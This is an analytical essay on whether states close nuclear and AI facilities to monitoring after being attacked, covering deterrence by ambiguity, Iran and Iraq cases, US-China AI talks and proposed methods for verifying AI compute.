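*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on monitoring AI development, describes how suspicion of a host state can reinforce itself. The host restricts access because it fears spying, the restrictions leave more doubt, and the doubters demand more intrusive access, which makes the fear worse. Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation on banning nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet Union offered three, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

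### When does closing pay?

The security side of the decision comes down to a comparison. A state stays open if

chance of attack when open × loss when open < chance of attack when closed × loss when closed

Inspections make an attack less likely because they reassure the rival, but they make an attack more damaging because the rival knows what to hit. With invented numbers, where 100 is the loss of everything in the programme:

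| | Open | Closed | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 60 = 18 | Stay open |
| After an attack | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 0.35 × 60 = 21 | Close |

The losses are the same in both rows. The attack has changed only the government's beliefs about how likely it is to be bombed. With these losses, openness is worth having only if it cuts the chance of attack by more than 40 per cent. Openness cut that chance by two-thirds before the attack, but by only a seventh afterwards. The government therefore closes, even though closing still makes an attack slightly more likely.

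With the same numbers, the state would stay open after an attack if a believable assurance brought the chance of attack when open below 0.21. It would also stay open if inspections revealed less and so brought the loss from an attack when open below 70. The rival could also threaten to attack a closed state, but the threat would have to raise the chance of attack when closed above 0.5, and the state would have to believe that opening up would spare it. Sanctions could work too. If closing brought sanctions that cost the state 10, the totals would be 30 for staying open and 31 for closing, so it would narrowly prefer to stay open. Iran's opponents had already used much of this pressure by the end of September 2025, when the older UN sanctions applied again.

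A government can also make the comparison separately for each site. Iran can open the Bushehr power plant at little risk and still hide its enriched uranium. But refusing selectively shows a rival which places matter. The political scientist Austin Long argued in Good Authority's *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* (2015) that American intelligence could concentrate on whatever Iran was most evasive about.

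A state can also stay open and hide the important work elsewhere, a choice the simple model leaves out. If nobody finds out, the state gets the low chance of attack that comes with openness and the smaller loss that comes with secrecy. With the figures from before the attack, its expected loss is 0.1 × 60 = 6, lower than with either honest openness or closing.

### How well does the model fit the record?

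After Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, Iraq stayed open to inspections but hid its important work. Syria did something similar after 2007, with less success. Neither government announced that it was ending inspections, so the model's choice between open and closed describes their behavior poorly.

Iraq's behavior after December 1998 fits the model better. Iraq had readmitted inspectors in November 1998 and was bombed anyway, so it had less to gain from readmitting them again. It did so only when the alternative was an invasion, much as the model implies for a state that thinks keeping inspectors out has become more dangerous than letting them in.

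North Korea and Russia each shut inspectors out before anyone attacked the sites concerned. The model doesn't account for what a state like North Korea gains by building a weapon unobserved, or for how Russia used its refusal of inspections to put pressure on the West over Ukraine.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Iran had also begun closing some sites before June 2025. The much larger loss of access after the bombing fits the model, but later events fit it less well. If fear of attack were the main reason, Iran should have opened up when the danger fell, yet inspectors did not get into any site for three months after the June 2026 memorandum with the United States. Iran might answer that diplomacy no longer meant safety, because both wars had begun during nuclear talks. Nobody can measure how great Iranian leaders thought the risk was, so this case cannot disprove the model and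 can give it only limited support.

### Did inspectors tell attackers anything new?

One objection is that attackers hardly need inspectors. Israel found and destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007 although no inspector had ever been there. Dozens of trained operatives working for Israel were already in Iran before the June 2025 war, according to Ynet's *Operation Narnia*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* even places the enrichment plant that inspectors have never managed to visit inside the Isfahan tunnel complex. If attackers already know this much, Iran protects little by refusing inspectors.

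The objection is stronger for large, fixed plants than for equipment that a state can move or remake. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, cites studies that found wartime strikes on nuclear facilities largely ineffective, in part because of poor intelligence. Long argued in 2015 that inspections could provide better intelligence. The nuclear agreement then under negotiation would put Iran's centrifuge factories under continuous surveillance, and Long thought this would help the United States build lists of targets. Destroying those factories could then stop Iran from rebuilding for years.

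Ten years later Israel bombed three centrifuge workshops in about a week. The agency once had cameras in at least one of them, at Isfahan, and Grossi said "we know this facility well" (IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (2)* (2025)). This fits Long's view but does not show that Israel learned about the workshop from inspectors, since its own agents could have found it.

Iran does not need proof to act on the suspicion. Suppose inspections in the model raise the loss from 60 to 100 only if their findings reach the attacker and tell it something new. After the attack, a government that thought the chance of this was one in two would expect to lose 80 if bombed while open. Its expected loss from staying open would be 0.3 × 80 = 24, compared with 21 from closing, so it would close. It would do the same at any chance above one in four. Before the attack, the same suspicion would not have mattered,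 because staying open was the better choice even if every finding leaked.

Shutting inspectors out did not save Iran from a second war, however. The strikes that began in February 2026 targeted Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields, the Associated Press reported. Secrecy about uranium could not protect these sites. On 2 March Grossi said he had no indication that the strikes had hit any nuclear installation, according to The Jerusalem Post, although Iran's ambassador said they had hit Natanz (The New Arab's *Iran's nuclear ambassador alleges that US-Israeli airstrikes targeted the Natanz enrichment facility*). Secrecy may not have protected the uranium either. Grossi later told an Argentine newspaper that the highly enriched uranium was still where it had been during the June 2025 war, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If he is right, deep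 tunnels probably did more to protect it than keeping inspectors out.

### The case for staying open

A state that has nothing to hide can use inspectors to prove it. Coe and Vaynman believe that thorough enough inspections would have satisfied the United States about Iraq and prevented the 2003 war. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group searched the country at modest cost after the invasion. But the group had the backing of an occupying army and could question captured officials. No government could offer inspectors those conditions and survive. The inspectors who returned to Iraq in late 2002 did not convince Washington.

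Iran's experience was also discouraging for states that hope inspections will protect them. On 17 June 2025 Grossi told CNN that the agency "did not have proof of a systemic effort" to build a weapon. The United States bombed Iran five days later. Inspectors can report favourably on a state, but the attacker decides whether to believe them. The agency's assessment of Iran was mixed anyway, since it had also said that it could not rule out diversion.

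Openness may do more to win over third countries. Long, warning American hawks, argued that bombing Iran without a clear violation would look like unprovoked war and could make the sanctions on it collapse, whereas bombing a state that had broken an agreement would attract much more support. An attacked state can use this to its advantage by keeping its inspectors and leaving the attacker to justify the strike. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981, when Iraq was admitting inspectors and had no known violation. Iran has done the opposite and has lost support on the IAEA's board.

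The most practical argument for openness is that it might prevent a second strike. An attacker who can't tell whether it destroyed a stock of uranium may bomb again to make sure, so hiding the damage is safest when the attacker already believes it succeeded. Inspectors could confirm that a successful strike left nothing worth bombing, but the state has a harder choice if the strike failed, because they would confirm that too.

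An attacked state would have less reason to hide its surviving material if that material were made less dangerous. The 2026 deal between the United States and Iran calls for diluting Iran's highly enriched uranium, which would leave Iran with less to protect and the attackers with less to destroy. Grossi has pointed out that his inspectors would have to see the uranium first. Iran's risk would be greatest after they found it and before the dilution was finished.

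## Does deliberate ambiguity deter another attack?

A state that hides what survived an attack may leave the attacker unsure whether it now has a weapon. Deliberate ambiguity is the policy of creating this doubt on purpose. It can deter an attacker looking for an easy target, but it can provoke one who fears that the state is about to finish a weapon, and that fear is usually why governments bomb strategic programmes.

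### When doubt deters and when it provokes

Suppose an attack would gain the attacker 10 if the state turned out to be unarmed, and cost it 40 if the state was armed. If p is the chance that the state is armed, attacking pays only while

10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p > 0

which means while p is below 20 per cent. The state does not need a weapon, as long as its enemy thinks there is more than one chance in five that it has one. Less doubt is enough if the weapon is more destructive. If attacking an armed state would cost 990, a 1 per cent chance would do.

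This calculation treats what the state has as fixed. A preventive attacker also thinks about what will happen if it waits. Say that living with an armed rival would cost it 30, and that r is the chance that a state which is still unarmed will finish a weapon if left alone. Striking an unarmed state now gains 10 + 30r, and the attack pays while p is below

(10 + 30r) / (50 + 30r)

If the state is building nothing, r is zero and the threshold is still 20 per cent. If it is certain to finish a weapon, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. A 30 per cent chance that the state is already armed would therefore deter an enemy that thought it had no programme, but not one that put r above about one in four.

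Secrecy can raise both p and r, and whether it helps depends on which it raises more. An attacker who was sure last month that a state had no weapon, but has since lost track of its material, will mostly revise r.

### Baliga and Sjöström's model

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that can refuse inspections and a big power that must guess why. The small power begins without advanced weapons and decides whether to start a programme, which may fail. It learns the result in private, then decides whether to admit inspectors. The big power then decides whether to attack. In the model, inspections impose little burden and are never wrong, so a state that refuses them does so for strategic reasons.

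The big power's leader may be a dove, a hawk or an opportunist. A dove won't attack and a hawk will, whether or not the small power is armed. An opportunist attacks only if the small power is unarmed, so doubt about whether it is armed can change only an opportunist's decision. The small power does not know which kind of leader it faces. The big power does not know whether the small power is a normal state or, with a small probability, a reckless one that might share its weapons with terrorists, and inspectors cannot determine this even if they can count the weapons.

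That last assumption makes ambiguity possible. If showing a weapon always made a state safer, every armed state would show its weapons, and everyone would know that a state that refused inspectors had none. In the model, an armed state that reveals its weapons may look reckless and be attacked for it. Armed states therefore keep quiet too, so others can't tell from a state's silence whether it is armed.

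The model always allows an outcome with full disclosure and another with full ambiguity. Under disclosure, opportunists attack any state they find unarmed, so the small power always tries to arm. Under ambiguity, a normal small power tries to arm only if the chance of attack is at least

cost of the programme / (chance that it succeeds × protection the weapons would give)

The table applies the model's formulas to invented numbers. The big power's gain from attacking an unarmed state is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50, and its gain from attacking an armed one is 50 lower. It loses 10 if it leaves an armed state alone, or 60 if that state is reckless, as one in twenty is. Programmes succeed half the time, weapons would reduce the harm an attack does to the small power by five-sixths, and the ratio above is 45 per cent. In the lower two rows, the big power's gain from attacking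 an unarmed state runs from 0 to 50, so there are almost no doves.

| Big power's possible leaders | Policy | Normal small power tries to arm | Attacked if unarmed | Attacked if armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half are doves | Disclosure | 100% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Half are doves | Ambiguity | 28% | 45% | 45% |
| Almost none are doves | Disclosure | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Almost none are doves | Ambiguity | 100% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

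When some states are doves, ambiguity greatly reduces arming but barely protects the unarmed. The chance of attack settles at 45 per cent because arming is just worth its cost at that level. If attacks were rarer, normal states would rely on doubt instead of weapons, which would make the doubt less convincing, and opportunists would realise that they could attack safely. Over all cases, an attack is more likely under ambiguity (45 per cent) than under disclosure (about 31 per cent).

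So in the model, the main argument for ambiguity is that it slows the spread of weapons. The cost ratio has to be in a middle range for every type of big-power leader to prefer ambiguity. If weapons are very expensive, the small power won't try to arm even when it has to disclose, and the big power loses nothing by insisting on inspections. If they are cheap, the small power will probably arm anyway, and at least some opportunists would rather know the result. With the invented numbers, that range is only about 44 to 48 per cent. The small power does about equally well under either policy.

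The lower rows are closer to the position of a state that has just been bombed and has good reason to think its enemy is not a dove. In these rows, doubt protects an unarmed state much better than disclosure would, but every small power also tries to arm. On these numbers, ambiguity after an attack gives a state time for a weapons programme but no longer substitutes for one.

Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power send a message first. A conciliatory message can persuade the small power not to arm, while a tough one, which amounts to a demand for inspections, leads it to arm. Because hawks also have a reason to sound conciliatory, the conciliatory message works only if the small power doesn't think the big power is much more likely to be a hawk than a dove. A government that has just carried out an air raid would struggle to meet that condition.

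The model leaves out half-finished programmes, which matter most after an attack. The two economists note in their conclusion that a state that has completed only some of the steps to a weapon may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive strike, while one that has completed them all may be fairly safe. They leave the problem for later work.

### Saddam's two audiences

Saddam Hussein needed the UN to believe that he had disarmed so that it would lift sanctions. He also feared Iran and did not want it to think him weak. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a paper in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, models this kind of problem. In the model, one adversary is inclined to attack a weak state and the other a state that is growing strong. Whether the state should stay ambiguous depends on how hawkish each adversary is and how good its intelligence is.

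Whether Saddam's ambiguity was deliberate is disputed. The case that it was comes largely from Kevin Woods and James Lacey, American analysts who worked on a two-year study of captured Iraqi documents and interviews with officials. At a meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, Woods said that "deterrence by doubt" was a requirement for Saddam in the region, though it harmed him internationally. Iraqi generals told Woods that internal threats came first, neighbours second and a Western coalition last. If Saddam ranked them the same way, he might well have risked American suspicion to keep Iran uncertain. Baliga and Sjöström quote another account by the same researchers, in which Saddam "flatly rejected" a suggestion that he remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

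Helfont (2023) argues in *The Iraq War’s Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that Saddam had no strategy of deterring attack by creating doubt about whether Iraq had WMD. Scholars have found no trace of one in millions of pages of Iraqi records. The general who coined the phrase "deterrence by doubt" later retracted the claim, saying that Western media reports had influenced him and that Saddam "never signaled the existence of WMD". In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told the regime's leaders that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw". Iraq had also been telling the world for a decade that it had no banned weapons, which would have undermined a bluff.

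If Saddam was not bluffing, there must be another explanation for why he did not clear up the doubt. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that sanctions were unlikely to be lifted whether Iraq admitted more about its past weapons or kept denying them. Iraq's leaders also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their policy. Saddam had made the truth harder to prove by having weapons secretly destroyed in 1991. According to the Iraq Survey Group, his adviser Amir al-Sa'adi thought that decision had harmed Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait.

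The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The archive's lack of any record of a planned campaign to make Iran believe in hidden weapons is strong evidence against one, since Saddam's government recorded a great deal, including its secret discussions of chemical and biological attacks in 1991. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that Saddam simply saw some advantage in leaving Iran unsure, because he need not have written that down or told anyone. But much of the evidence for even this weaker claim comes from Saddam and his officials after their defeat. Saddam told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had feared an Iranian invasion, and Piro inferred that this was why he had left the doubt in place.

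There is little evidence that Iraq's ambiguity deterred Iran. Iran did not invade, but senior Iraqis considered an invasion unlikely for other reasons, including the poor readiness of Iran's forces. Ambiguity also did not prevent smaller attacks. In April 2001, Iran fired more than 60 missiles at an Iranian opposition group's bases in Iraq.

The harm from ambiguity is easier to see. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 mainly to prevent suspected nuclear armament, because it expected a nuclear Iraq to shift the balance of power greatly and quickly. On this view, American leaders thought Iraq would soon become too dangerous to attack, and their mistaken intelligence in 2002 made r look high. Other scholars give more weight to other motives. But if this motive mattered at all, the doubt about Iraq's weapons that might have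 restrained Iran also gave Washington a reason to attack soon.

### Opacity with a real weapon behind it

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbours have long assumed that it does, so p in the arithmetic above is already close to 100 per cent. Its policy, usually called opacity, therefore serves a different purpose from Saddam's silence. The weapons deter attack, and by staying silent Israel avoids some of the political consequences of having them. Baliga and Sjöström quote a press account that makes the same point, that an explicit deterrent "could invite sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East".

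An attacked state cannot copy Israel's ambiguity unless it already has the weapon and its enemies believe it does. Israel also never joined the NPT, so it can refuse inspectors without breaking a promise or alarming other states. Even a real arsenal did not stop Iraq from firing missiles at Israeli cities in 1991 or Iran from doing so in June 2025.

For a while, North Korea was deliberately ambiguous about whether it had nuclear weapons. One of its vice foreign ministers told visiting American scientists that the United States might act against it if they reported that it already had them. In 2006 North Korea ended the ambiguity by testing a bomb, evidently having decided that being believed was worth the sanctions.

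### Iran since 2025

Iran officially says it does not seek nuclear weapons, and there is no public sign that its leadership has changed this position. Libnanews' *Iran : la doctrine nucléaire reste en débat* (2026) reported on 3 November that Mohsen Rezai, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, said no new official decision had altered the country's nuclear doctrine. It also reported that Manouchehr Mottaki, a former foreign minister, called for Iran to re-examine its NPT membership.

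Nine days later the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called an overhaul of Iran's defence doctrine "inevitable" and asked that withdrawal from the NPT be considered, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Assembly of Experts* (2026). This carries more weight than a newspaper column because the Assembly is a state institution, but like the withdrawal bills in parliament, it is still a request for a decision that belongs to the Leader.

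Nobody has shown that Iran meant to deter an attack by keeping its enemies uncertain. It may be hiding its enriched uranium only to protect it from bombing. Even if Iran did want to deter an attack this way, its ambiguity produced close to the worst combination of p and r for deterrence. Before the bombing in June 2025, inspectors could account for nearly all of that uranium, so p was very low. The missing uranium and the speeches about doctrine then raised r much more than p, because they suggested what Iran might do next.

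Hiding the stock did not prevent a second war in February 2026, though that war was about more than uranium. Secrecy could still have more effect later, but Iran would first have to get through years with the material hidden. Its enemies would then find it harder to rule out a finished weapon, and p might eventually pass the threshold.

### Could a hidden AI model deter an attack?

No state is known to have tried to deter an attack with an AI model that it refused to show. All the claims in this section are therefore untested inferences from the conditions above.

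A nuclear weapon has an advantage as a hidden threat because everybody knows what it does, so the enemy need only wonder whether it exists. With a hidden model, such as one that could break into an enemy's power grid or military networks, the enemy must also wonder whether it is as good as the state implies. If the enemy thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model exists and a 30 per cent chance that such a model would work as threatened, the combined chance is 15 per cent. That is below the 20 per cent threshold, so the enemy would expect to gain by attacking.

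To deter an attack, the model must also be usable after one. Its owner can secretly copy the trained file to many places, but a large model needs a lot of compute to run, and data centers are hard to hide and easy to bomb. If the enemy sees a 30 per cent chance that a working model exists, and an even chance that its owner could still run an existing model after a strike, then it sees only a 15 per cent chance that the owner could use one afterward. Spare compute at a secret site might do more to deter an attack than improving the model would.

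Could the state prove its claim by a demonstration? A nuclear test shows that a bomb works without teaching anyone how to stop the next one. If a model finds a flaw in an enemy's software and its owner uses the flaw to make a point, the enemy can repair it. The demonstration uses up part of the threat. There are ways round this:

- The state could reveal a few flaws and let the enemy infer that it has more.
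- It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a flaw, a short code that does not reveal the flaw but that anyone can check against it later. Once the enemy had repaired the flaw, the state could disclose it and prove that it had known all along.
- It could solve hard problems that the enemy had set, which would show general ability without exposing any particular weapon.

All of these show what the model can do without handing it over, but not that it would still be running after an attack. Solving assigned problems also would not prove that the model could do damage. A frightening display might even backfire, as Baliga and Sjöström describe, by convincing the enemy that the model's owner is reckless.

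Commercial incentives also make ambiguity harder to maintain. Their model leaves out benefits, such as prestige, that a state gets only if others know about its weapons, and they note that ambiguity fails if these benefits are large. AI developers earn money and attract staff by showing what their models can do. If a country's companies normally release their best work within months, a rival would need a reason to believe that the country is hiding a much stronger model. A government could create that reason by taking over development and stopping releases, but the sudden stop would itself alarm the rival.

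An unfinished AI model is also more usable than an unfinished bomb. A state with three-quarters of the enriched uranium it needs has no weapon. But developers save copies of a model during training, and one saved three-quarters of the way through may already be quite useful, while the previous generation of models still works. An AI power is therefore seldom completely unarmed, which should help it to deter. But its rival may fear the next model much more than the present one. A huge data center under construction would then have the same effect as the missing uranium in Iran's case, because the rival can infer little from it about what the state can do today but a good deal about what it may be able to do next year. If the rival expects the next model to be decisive, the state's best chance of deterring a strike is to show convincingly what it could do in reply with its existing models.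 Refusing to say how far along the new model is would mostly add to the rival's fear.

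## Would an attacked AI power close its data centers to monitoring?

An AI power that let a rival monitor its data centers would probably stop inspections and live measurement within days of an open strike. After covert sabotage, it would more likely restrict access to the affected site and keep most of the monitoring in place. No AI power has yet accepted this kind of monitoring from a rival, so if someone bombed an American or Chinese data center today, the victim would have almost no monitoring to end.

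### What the United States and China have agreed

The current talks go back to a May 2026 summit in Beijing, after which China confirmed that it and the US would hold an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026)). The two governments held the first session in September as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to talk again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026)).

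A government uses the incident channel only when it chooses to report on itself, so the other government can't use the channel to check anything. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House had not defined an incident. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

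Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the dialogue to cover methods of testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The results made public were vaguer. On 20 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xi called more generally for coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*,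 2026).

In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) noted that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Inspectors in a data center could not check compliance, because whether an officer approves a strike depends on procedures in a command post.

No two rival powers are known to exchange declarations of their data centers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the September agreement as covering the incident channel, further talks and military crisis communications.

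An exchange of declarations also seems unlikely soon. Days after the Washington summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting the dialogue drift toward "global governance", while China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global governance of AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The two governments also had different priorities at their first AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

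For now, China learns more about American AI from American companies than from the US government. The companies announce large data centers to attract investors and publish reports on what their new models can do. An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to tell the US government where their largest computing clusters were and how powerful they were, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States has therefore already asked companies for something close to a data-center declaration, though it kept the information private.

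A few outsiders also work inside the American laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like that of its own employees. OpenAI (2026) named four such organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish their findings, but the companies can redact some of them. After an attack, the US government could classify this work or bar foreign staff from it. China would have no grounds to complain, because no one had promised it the information.

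### What the proposed methods need from the host

Researchers have worked out in some detail how rival powers could check each other's AI development. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) found that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible. They are still hopeful because more access, such as physical inspection of data centers, can often substitute for the missing technology, which would let governments reach an agreement sooner. But an early agreement would rely heavily on visits that the host could refuse.

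*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

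The layers of monitoring overlap, so a state that fooled one would still have to fool the rest. If each layer missed a violation 40 per cent of the time and they failed independently, all six would miss it only 0.4 per cent of the time. But a host government could remove most of them with one order. If only a whistleblower programme survived, the chance of a miss would return to 40 per cent. Redundancy therefore protects much better against secret cheating than against open refusal, though a rival facing open refusal at least knows that it has lost monitoring.

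**Declarations** would list each large data center and its chips, and perhaps the biggest training runs. An old list would still show where the buildings are, but the chips may have been moved. One current type of Nvidia rack holds 72 chips and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so a state could move 10,000 chips in roughly ten lorry loads.

**Chip inventories** would test the declarations. By the sampling formula that nuclear inspectors use, an inspector in a data center with 100,000 chips would need to check the identity of only about 230, chosen at random, to have a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 1,000 were missing. The host would have to open every hall.

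**Measurement** would show what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips exchange data constantly when training a large model, and a device on the network cables could look for that pattern. The chips could also keep records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is training, while the developer keeps a full record of the run. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the declared training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. A fingerprint that matched no declared run would suggest hidden training.

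**Staff interviews** could reveal projects that monitoring instruments were not designed to detect. But they would be much harder to conduct after sabotage, because investigators would be searching for an insider and employees who talked to foreigners would look suspicious.

| Method | How the host can stop it | Time needed | What the rival still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Withhold the next update | Until the update is due | The last list |
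| Chip inventories | Refuse the next count | Hours | A count that ages as chips move |
| Inspections | Turn visitors away | Hours | Notes from earlier visits |
| Network devices | Unplug them | Minutes | Data already sent |
| On-chip records | Block reports or withhold the chips | Minutes to hours | Stored records, if the chips survive and the host later produces them |
| Staff interviews | Forbid staff to talk | Hours | Occasional leaks |

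On-chip records are the most promising entry in the table. Unlike the cameras that Iran removed from its centrifuge workshops, a chip could keep recording while inspectors were away. But a strike might destroy some of those chips, and the host could claim that the strike had destroyed others too.

Some researchers have suggested chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. The host could not end this control without losing the use of its chips. But whoever issued the licences could shut down the host's AI industry without a military attack, so a state that feared attack would be unlikely to install such chips.

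### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a data company. If a state made an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might start by covertly sabotaging training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, and finally bomb the data centers. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the great powers' position.

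Deterrence by sabotage requires more intelligence gathering than nuclear deterrence. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation only has to detect an attack on itself, while one that threatens to sabotage an AI project has to know, before the project succeeds, how far along it is and whether it is a bid for dominance at all. The first act of sabotage may end the saboteur's access to that information, because the target could close its data centers to monitoring.

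Suppose one large AI project in ten is a real bid for dominance. With monitoring in place, the rival flags 80 per cent of the real bids and 5 per cent of the ordinary projects, so about 64 per cent of the projects it flags are real bids. Suppose the host then closes its data centers, and the rival, using poorer evidence, flags 50 per cent of the real bids and 20 per cent of the ordinary projects. Now only about 22 per cent of the projects it flags are real bids. If it attacked every project it flagged, nearly four in five of its targets would be harmless.

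The proposal's main answer is that if inspections end, states can still use espionage, which doesn't need the host's permission. AI companies employ many people who can be bribed or hacked, and a state that can corrupt a training run must already have an insider or malicious code in place. This is a good reply for the first attack. But the victim would then hunt for that insider or code, so the attacker might lose its best source of intelligence by using it for sabotage.

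Hendrycks and his co-authors also suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting. Such a system would read code and commands on site and report only whether the project was complying, keeping everything else confidential. That might make inspections acceptable in calmer times, but a government whose data center had just suffered a software attack would be very reluctant to let its rival's inspection software run there.

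Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the proposal overestimates what rivals can see even before anyone attacks. A rival might watch every large building and chip shipment and still miss an advance in algorithms that lets a developer do much more with the same hardware. If Arnold is right, rivals already see too little to target the threat of sabotage well, and closing the data centers would leave them seeing even less.

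Secrecy also makes this kind of deterrence harder. If a spoiled training run looks like an ordinary fault, the host has no reason to shut anyone out, but it also hasn't been warned. The attacker can make the warning clear by admitting the attack, but then the host knows that a rival got inside.

### Reasons to close

A published location can become a target, as Iran feared with its uranium. This concern is weaker for large data centers, because companies announce them and commercial satellites can photograph them. An attacker would gain more from details that only monitoring would show, such as which hall was training the most important model, where the spare chips were, or which cooling system had no backup.

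Espionage is the stronger reason to close the data centers to monitoring. A trained AI model is a file, and a copy is as good as the original, whereas a nuclear inspector can't carry off a state's enriched uranium. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. Someone could send it out of the building in about two and a quarter hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit per second. A monitoring device that copied the traffic between chips would be close to that data. Engineers can limit what such a device can send, but the host would have to trust that they had done so.

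After sabotage, the host would also have to ask how the attacker got in. It would have an obvious reason to suspect monitoring devices, since outsiders designed them and they sit beside the chips. Iran voiced the same suspicion about the IAEA's cameras at Karaj. The suspicion would be harder to dismiss if the device sent live data to the country that had probably carried out the attack.

### Reasons to stay open

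Unlike a uranium enrichment plant, an AI company has customers to reassure. Foreign governments and firms that rely on American or Chinese models would want to know whether an attack had interrupted the service or corrupted the model, and so would investors. Since 2023, American rules have required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but the attorney general can delay disclosure for reasons of national security.

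These pressures encourage a company to tell customers and shareholders what happened. They give it little reason to keep a rival's inspectors in the building, because it can publish an account of an attack and still unplug every monitoring device. The rival also learns whatever the public learns, so commercial disclosure would probably give it at least some information, though much less than an inspection agreement would provide.

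Suppliers could apply more direct pressure if the host depended on them. The United States could make chip exports to China conditional on monitoring, for example. But Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there had been a "paucity" of Chinese orders for it. He attributed this to China's efforts to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. China would not lose much if it were cut off from chips it already orders few of.

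The United States has more leverage outside China. In the same week, the US government tightened its restrictions on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The owners of those data centers can keep records of what their customers use, and Beijing cannot order them to stop.

The incident channel is the part an attacked state has most reason to keep. If a damaged model started to behave dangerously, both countries might want to know quickly, and a government that suspected sabotage could use the channel to ask before it retaliated. Russia kept sending notices of missile launches after it suspended New START, for a similar reason. Still, if the attacked state honestly reported a spoiled training run, the saboteur would learn that the attack had worked.

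### How far the nuclear cases apply

Private companies own most of the large American data centers, whereas Iran's government owns its enrichment plants, so the US government would need legal powers to let foreign inspectors in. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent than the NPT in this respect, because its inspectors visit private plants. The 1998 American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Congress would probably want the president to have a similar power over visits to data centers, and a president would find it easy to justify using it after an attack.

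Data centers also have many more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium does. The same chips can train a model one week and handle hospital records the next, so owning many of them would not in itself be evidence of a violation. This also makes it harder to interpret a decision to close them to inspectors. When North Korea cut the seals on its spent fuel, there were few innocent explanations for what it would do next, but a closed data center might just be serving its customers, who might object to foreign inspectors near their data even in peacetime.

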